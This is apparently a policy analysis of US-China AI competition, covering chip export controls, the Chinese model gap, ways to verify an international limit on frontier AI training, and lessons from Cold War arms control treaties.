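Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies. Nvidia instead emphasized a review that lasted more than half a year and strict conditions on each approval. IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* says Nvidia halted sales amid growing scrutiny in Washington. The applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests the sellers expected plenty of customers. Demand may have been weak by November, but American red tape and pressure from Beijing could both have weakened it.

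Chinese buyers also have reason to doubt that permission will last. On 13 November, Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should receive nothing better than the H100, an older chip than the H200. A week later, he said Trump had drawn a "very firm line" at the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*.

### Whether controls slow China or speed it up

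Supporters of the export controls say that China is short of computing power. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though it covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

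China's own factories have not filled the gap. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The US government later approved the sale of more than four times as many H200-class chips. Other analysts put Huawei's output much higher, and it has probably grown since, but Bessent still considers China many years behind.

Opponents reply that every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Trump made this argument on 20 November. According to KJZZ, he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

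Whether American sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers depends on what limits their output. If Huawei could make more chips but lacked customers, every H200 sold in China might replace a Huawei chip. But if Huawei already sells everything that Chinese factories can produce, imported chips add to China's total. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory make the second case more likely for now, because they restrict Huawei's supply while the controls on finished chips increase demand for its products.

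Export controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, who will gain money and practice and in ten years may need nothing from abroad. The controls would then have delayed China in the 2020s but deprived Washington of its leverage in the 2030s. Amodei accepts this tradeoff because he expects the critical period of AI development to come soon. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 should be much less willing to accept it.

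### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Better algorithms explain only part of the gap in compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer that is six months behind needs about 1.7 times less, which leaves a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. Some of that may be error, because Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and some may reflect Chinese engineers' skill at working with scarce hardware, but much of the rest could come from copying.

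A developer that uses distillation can copy only the answers the stronger model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 failed at the hardest exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse many such requests, which would leave few good answers to copy. British and American testers used versions of the American models with those safeguards switched off.

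If that is right, safeguards and delayed releases both prevent misuse and protect a lead. They protect it best in dangerous fields and hardly at all in ordinary programming, where companies have to show customers what their models can do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

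Stealing a model's weights would close the gap immediately, including in the fields that safeguards protect. The thief would still need chips to run the model widely and researchers to build the next one, so the gap could open again within months. American export law now protects weights slightly less than it did. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for exporting them (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Washington had never enforced that requirement, and theft remains illegal, but companies may now store their models in more places where spies could try to reach them.

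### If AI does the research

Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the speed of AI research. China reaches the same point seven months later. By then, American developers have made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old speed, so the gap in capability is three times as large.

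What happens next depends on chips. If China's research also triples in speed, the gap in capability stops growing, and China again reaches each level seven months after the United States. But automated researchers need computing power to operate and to run experiments. If China has fewer chips and its research only doubles in speed, it falls further behind. A year later, the gap is 33 months of progress at the old speed, and China is 11 months late instead of seven. If the leader's research kept speeding up, the gap would widen even faster, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. The chip controls could therefore matter much more after research is automated than they have so far.

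Theft would also matter more. If a spy stole the first model capable of tripling research speed, China would avoid the seven-month wait. It would still have fewer chips, but its research would speed up along with America's.

There is little sign of such a runaway lead yet. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Coding may be a small part of what limits research, and experiments still take time however quickly a model writes them. An acceleration inside a laboratory might also not show up in an index of test scores until the company released the results. The straight line is reassuring about the past two years, but it is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can also choose and interpret experiments.

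### What would settle the matter

Some of these questions will be answered soon by how long Chinese models take to match the jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If one matches it in private tests by early 2027, the gap will have stayed under a year through one of the largest advances UK AISI has seen, and a bloc should not plan on having much time. If none has matched it by the end of 2027, the lead in the field most relevant to a first strike is longer than the 2026 measurements implied.

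How Chinese companies train their next models will show how well the chip controls are working. A Chinese frontier model trained entirely on Huawei chips, at ten times the scale of Kimi K2.5, would be strong evidence that China was close to self-sufficiency in chips. If Chinese companies instead struggle to replace the overseas computing they lose under the November rule, the controls are working better than the small gap between American and Chinese models suggests.

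Automated research is harder to judge from outside, because that requires knowing how much faster a laboratory now improves its models with the same number of chips, and whether its rivals gain as much. Companies could give evaluators those figures without publishing their methods. Until they do, each government will have to guess whether the other is seven months behind or about to move far ahead.

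## Whether an agreement could be verified

Governments that can't tell how far ahead a rival is will not simply trust its promises. Verification would have to show China and the United States that each other's companies had stopped at an agreed limit. Sending inspectors is the most convincing way to do this, but they would enter the buildings where each country keeps its most valuable technology.

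### What inspections give away

Monitoring an arms agreement has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difficulty of doing both is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman say it had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments stayed suspicious, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the most successful naval limits covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

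In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that has promised not to arm can try to do so secretly. In each period, its attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is the total value of the deal to both states, compared with its collapse. G is what the cheat would gain from success, compared with the same collapse, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for later periods, a deal can hold if:

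[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The deal then needs at least a one in three chance of detecting a failed attempt. If spies have only a 20 per cent chance of detecting one, the states need inspections. But no deal is possible if inspections would reveal so much to the other state that attacking became more attractive than keeping the deal.

Inspectors in an AI data centre might copy a model's weights, learn how its developer trained it, or identify cables that a saboteur could cut. They might also discover that the race is close, which can lead both sides to take more risks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a list of who owns chips is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips are doing. Rivals could therefore agree to count chips long before they agreed to let each other inspect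 their software.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say an ideal verification system would prove compliance without exposing either side's most important secrets. One possible method is a sealed computer that examines the secrets and reports only "pass" or "fail". Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that workable approaches exist for some agreements, but they expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

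### Why large clusters are the natural target

Most proposals focus on large clusters of chips because a small cluster takes too long to train a powerful model. Assume that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 of these chips would take:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Sixteen chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a rate about two and a half times as high. The table adds a larger training run and the power each cluster would draw. The power figures are based on the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

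| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes a cluster that uses as much power as a small town. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would also have to look for clusters of 1,000 chips, which are much easier to hide.

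### Finding the chips

Intelligence agencies can look for data centres without the other government's permission. Cooling equipment is the clearest sign in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. One image classifier detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four sites below that.

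Those results come from a single open study, which assumed that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that images are also unlikely to show whether a data centre is running AI. Spies and intercepted messages might supply the missing evidence, but a government may be unable to show it to anyone else.

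Electricity records can also help investigators find data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 AI chips would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators would need the electricity company's help, and a developer with its own generators might not appear in the company's records.

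Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Owners would register their chips and report every sale or move, and manufacturers would document each new chip's journey from the factory to a data centre. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and a new one would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

Older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that investigators could trace many of the others but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Those million chips probably have many owners, but a secret project would need only a small fraction of the chips. Ten thousand chips as fast as H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

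Inspectors could check the register by visiting data centres and comparing serial numbers. If a site had declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The owner might bring the chips back before each visit or install fakes, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest cameras and jointly guarded exits. Inspectors would learn the layout of the building but would not see any of the country's code.

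### Checking what the chips are doing

An owner can break the rules with chips it has declared. One way to prevent this is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together must constantly share large updates to its weights, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and slow connections to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the limits might also block permitted uses such as video, and developers are finding ways to train models with much less communication.

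*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later compare it with what the owner had declared. Baker and colleagues discuss similar devices inside a data centre, which would sample the data passing between servers or chips. Both sides would have to examine the devices for hidden functions, since a device that monitors a network could also be used to spy on it.

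*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced a more thorough method, which later researchers have developed. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and developers would keep records of the training that produced them. Inspectors could then check these records by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether they got roughly the same weights.

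A cheat could try to forge records that passed this test, or declare one training run and hide another. To rule out a hidden run, inspectors have to account for nearly all the time the chips were available. If they could account for only 95 per cent of that time on 10,000 H100s, the owner could secretly use the equivalent of 500 chips and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days.

Power sensors could help inspectors reduce that margin. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including when it was training a model while supposedly serving customers. A government might change how training runs to disguise it, and Scher and Thiergart note that it could accept a 20 per cent slowdown if this made the work look like ordinary use.

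The trusted computer is difficult to build because the inspectors' government fears false results and the developer's government fears theft. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors' side supply and guard the chips, while the developer's side controls everything that leaves the room, including people and messages.

AI chips could also help verify their own use. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to each other. With such features, a chip could produce a signed record of its work or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. Timed signals between the chip and servers around the world could show roughly where the chip was.

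This would give inspectors the most detailed view, but they would have to trust chips that a rival might have designed or tampered with. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security of an Intel component in 2020. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that attackers can also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and timing. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to put a separate security processor beside each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

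Whistleblowers could expose secret data centres and misuse of declared ones. Their value depends on how many people know the secret. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, a project with 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure in a year, while one with 20 people would have an 18 per cent chance. A government could lower those chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Inspectors could also interview staff, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse any improved lie detector they developed for these interviews.

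### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long some of these methods would take to develop or put in place, assuming strong political support.

| Method | Estimated time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, chip registers and counts by inspectors | Less than a year | Finding older chips and getting access |
| Jointly guarded exits from data centres | Less than two years | Admitting a rival's guards |
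| Slow connections between groups of chips | No figure, but probably only minor changes to existing equipment | New ways to train with little communication |
| Location checks by timed signals | Two to four years | Protecting the secret key that identifies each chip |
| Security processor beside each chip | One to two years, then about a year to produce and install | Building a case that both sides trust |
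| Full security inside new AI chips | Three to five years | Trusting the designers and factories |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Re-running training needs a trusted computer and better ways to detect forged records, both of which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. They expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a capable government could evade the methods built into or attached to chips.

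Governments could start verifying an agreement soon if they accepted intrusive inspections. Better technology would mainly let them verify the same things while revealing less sensitive information. That matters a great deal between the United States and China, which accuse each other of spying, but the need to protect secrets does not by itself make verification impossible.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent kinds of evidence. If three methods each independently missed 40 per cent of violations, only about 6 per cent would get past all three. However, a state that cheats will choose the least protected route. If inspectors caught 99 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at secret ones, it would build a secret site, and the system would be only about 30 per cent effective. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting hidden chips and preventing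 countries from acquiring new ones unnoticed receive the least attention in existing proposals.

### How the target could shrink

*The Closing Window* (2026) says that limits on training work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit remain harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a month-long training run that now needs 100,000 H100s would need about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. It would need about 1,200 in four years and 140 in six.

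Developers might also spread a training run across many small sites. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this could defeat rules that apply only to large clusters. He recommends chip tracking, financial investigations, whistleblowing and limits on the memory in a cluster. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. Such measures could make cheating harder but would put more ordinary computer users under surveillance.

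Counting training compute also misses much of what happens after training. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had started a large new training run and still not know whether a developer was improving an existing model, giving it more computing power for each problem, or running many copies of it as automated researchers. One remedy is to keep the weights of powerful models inside closely monitored data centres, but this would not work for models whose weights are already public.

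*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could verify research limits like those in MIRI's draft. Because some research needs little hardware, inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and informants. These methods provide weaker verification than counting chips and are more threatening to people who are doing nothing wrong.

### How good verification must be

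Verification does not have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating unattractive and give the other side time to respond before a breakout succeeds. For a secret AI project, this means:

time to detect it + time to confirm it and respond < time the cheat needs for a decisive advantage

Suppose a breakout takes 12 months, inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting it each month, and a government needs two months to confirm the finding and respond. Inspectors then have ten months to find the project and an 89 per cent chance of doing so. If the breakout takes only six months, they have four months to find it, and their chance falls to 59 per cent. To get back to 89 per cent, they would need to raise their monthly chance of detection from 20 to 43 per cent.

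In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) explains why the available time might shrink during a pause. In his model, a country six months behind gets much of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. But Gan assumes compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so after two years, a follower that secretly resumed development could close the same gap in 5.7 months.

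With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, the agreement lasts about 19 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than it is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These results describe one invented case and are not forecasts, but they strengthen the case for capping chip production during a long pause, as MIRI's draft allows.

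Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make violations at least 100 times slower or more costly. A slowdown of that size would stretch the 29-day training run above to about eight years. This is a demanding standard, but even an eightfold slowdown would make the run last more than seven months.

Verification also has to give each government enough confidence to hold back. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of complying. If inspectors would catch 70 per cent of violations in time and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would raise its confidence to 77 per cent. That is just above the 75 per cent needed in the earlier assurance game, but below the 88 per cent needed by a state that fears domination. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations, a clean report would raise its confidence to 91 per cent, which is enough in either case.

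Verification would produce false alarms, and a government that treated every one as a breakout would soon destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, and pausing particular clusters if doubts remain. Each step takes time, so the rules should set deadlines before any incident occurs.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

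Much of the disagreement about verification is over claims that people could test without a treaty. A government could hide several clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips in its own country and ask an ally's analysts to find them. If the analysts found most of the larger clusters within a few months, satellites and intelligence could help verify a limit on very large training runs. If they found almost none, any agreement would have to depend on tracking chips from the factory.

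Cloud companies could test whether inspectors can detect misuse of declared chips. One team would secretly train a model on 1 per cent of a large cluster while running normal services on the rest. A second team, not told whether any hidden training was taking place, would look for it using power sensors, network records and re-runs of training. The companies would have to report false alarms as well, because inspectors who accused every honest company would be useless. The test should also use the latest methods for training over slow connections.

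The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy technology, using security features in chips. The pilot is encouraging evidence that a company will let a friendly government test a model without handing it over, but it doesn't show that the same chips would withstand an attack by a hostile intelligence agency.

American and Chinese engineers could begin with a small trusted computer that contained no valuable models. Each side would try to steal planted secrets from it and falsify its results, then share any methods that worked. If both sides still succeeded after several rounds of repairs, governments would have to rely on inspectors and cameras for now. If both failed, sceptics in each country would have evidence from their own engineers that the computer could check a rival's training records without revealing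 their own.

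## How far Cold War arms control and alliances are a guide

American and Soviet scientists ran a joint experiment in 1988, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They wanted to know whether their instruments could verify the limit on the size of tests in a treaty their governments had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. Both governments ratified it in 1990.

People on nearly every side of the AI debate appeal to Cold War precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

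### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The first version of the offer, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, came largely from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

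Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan for atomic control to the UN, made it harder for Moscow to accept. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with every atomic weapon destroyed within three months. He also proposed that each country punish its own violators. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

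Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore. Soviet leaders would have seen any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States as a threat to the Soviet state's survival.

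An AI treaty would raise the same problem of who goes first as the Baruch Plan did, since China would have to open its data centres while it was still behind. MIRI's draft treaty avoids one of Baruch's mistakes by giving China a veto, but it does not solve this problem. However, the gap between the United States and China is much smaller than the gap in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the changes that might have made a deal possible then.

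### Hotlines and rules of the road

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the original hotline. It proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

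The hotline worked because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, but in an AI incident like the Chengdu example, a government may first have to ask a company what its system is doing.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet vessels on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and to signal their intentions. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and it stayed in force when relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

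Each navy had a selfish reason to follow the rules, since a collision could sink its own ship. A similar agreement on AI might require agents to identify themselves and stay out of the computer systems of hospitals and power grids. Developers have less to lose than a ship's captain if their agents break the rules, so governments would have to add penalties.

These arrangements are also less certain to work with China. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China has often cut off crisis communication to show displeasure, whereas the Soviet Union had come to treat it as a practical necessity.

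### Limits on missiles

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The talks failed because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused American demands to inspect both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that this obstacle had disappeared by the early 1970s because nuclear missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. American analysts could tell them apart in satellite images, so the United States stopped demanding inspections.

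The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) then produced two agreements in 1972. One capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country missile defences at two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance.

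SALT capped launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage developers to improve their models in other ways. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits SALT with preparing the way for deeper cuts. Those cuts came nearly two decades later, and an AI agreement may not have that much time.

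The ABM Treaty survived serious cheating because the cheating was slow. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely argue for six years because one radar could not defend the whole Soviet Union. But a government might have only months to respond to a secret training run.

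The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 of them, more than two thirds of which were Soviet. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed, and monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. Officials worried that inspectors would see other weapons, so the treaty ended inspections after 13 years.

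A complete ban on a type of missile made checking easier, because finding a single one proved cheating. Stationing inspectors at the gates of missile factories is also a good precedent for counting the chips that leave a data centre. But the elimination of an AI model is harder to verify than that of a missile, because a developer who deletes a model in front of inspectors may have a copy elsewhere.

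The political conditions for arms control may be harder to repeat than the inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts because he wanted to end an arms race that his country could not afford, and neither Trump nor Xi is in that position over AI. The treaties also have not lasted. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty, left that one in 2019. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

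### Stopping the spread

Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is part of the reason. It allowed the five states that had already tested a bomb to keep their weapons, while the other members gave up the right to build any. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

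The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have to enter members' plants because the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use these inspections for industrial espionage. They accepted the inspections partly because they would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

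The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a violation to the Security Council but can't punish anyone. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

Hatz cites work by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing share a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. But China gains partners by releasing open-weight models, which any terrorist can download, whereas the superpowers never made a working bomb publicly available.

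*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a nuclear-style regime could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easily accessible, it points to the rules for genetic engineering. Frontier training fits the first description today, but the capabilities it produces fit the second better as they become cheaper to reproduce.

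### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of germ weapons, but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 told the British how large the programme was, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992.

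Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. He could take that risk because the United States would still have nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated. A government that expected a secret superintelligence to give its rival control of the world could not take the same risk. An unverified ban would therefore appeal mainly to governments that share Tegmark's view that superintelligence would be useless to its owner.

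The defector's case also shows that whistleblowers are valuable but dangerous to rely on. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, yet more than a decade passed before one reached the West with a detailed account.

### Why some technologies resist arms control

Vaynman and Volpe ask why governments could inspect reactors but could not agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. They classified 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian versions and by integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Governments need closer inspections when military and civilian versions look alike, and those inspections reveal more secrets when the technology is widely used.

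| | Military and civilian versions look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| The technology has few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreement is possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material |
| The technology is everywhere | Agreement is possible with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, space weapons from the 1970s |

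Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as the technology changed. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because early military satellites were easy to recognise. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Moscow wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle, and Washington refused. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American satellites.

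Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control and call the difficulties of controlling it "insurmountable". Military and civilian AI may differ only in code that outsiders can't see, and the same techniques will be used in weapons, banks and factories. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans military AI but permits civilian AI.

This argument is weaker against a limit on all frontier training, because inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from small ones, whatever the models were for. That is closer to counting missiles. Inspections would still expose commercial secrets, and countries would give up civilian benefits that a nuclear treaty would let them keep. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence on the dead zone is also thin. It covers five cases, and one of them, motor vehicles, is a technology few governments have ever wanted to ban.

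Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, as the Incidents at Sea agreement did. They acknowledge that a government could then respond only after the damage was done, so this approach suits stray agents but not superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they also propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. This might help with weapons, but a general-purpose model can be dangerous without any military label.

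### Where the comparison breaks down

The table sets out seven differences between nuclear weapons and frontier AI, and how each affects the chances of an agreement.

| | Nuclear weapons in the Cold War | Frontier AI | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder, though there is a precedent |
| Civilian use | Narrow, mainly electricity | The same model serves businesses and armies | Harder |
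| Counting and copying | Missiles are visible and uranium is scarce | Ability comes in degrees and weights are easy to copy | Harder |
| Proof of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No mass-casualty event, and experts disagree | Harder |
| Value of a lead | Four years of monopoly brought limited power | A lead of months may vanish or grow | Depends which happens |
| Point at which a state has enough | A secure second strike | None yet known | Harder |
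| Trade between the rivals | Very little | Heavy | Could help or hurt |

Private companies are less of a barrier to arms control than they seem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the industry helped negotiate limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. But chemical companies had no plans to make nerve gas, so the treaty had little effect on their business, whereas a cap on frontier AI would prohibit the product that AI companies most want to build.

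Countries would also give up more by restraining AI than by restraining nuclear weapons, because the same frontier models have both civilian and military uses. A country could promise not to build a bomb and still have nuclear power stations, but if it stopped training frontier models, it would forgo better medicine and software as well as better weapons.

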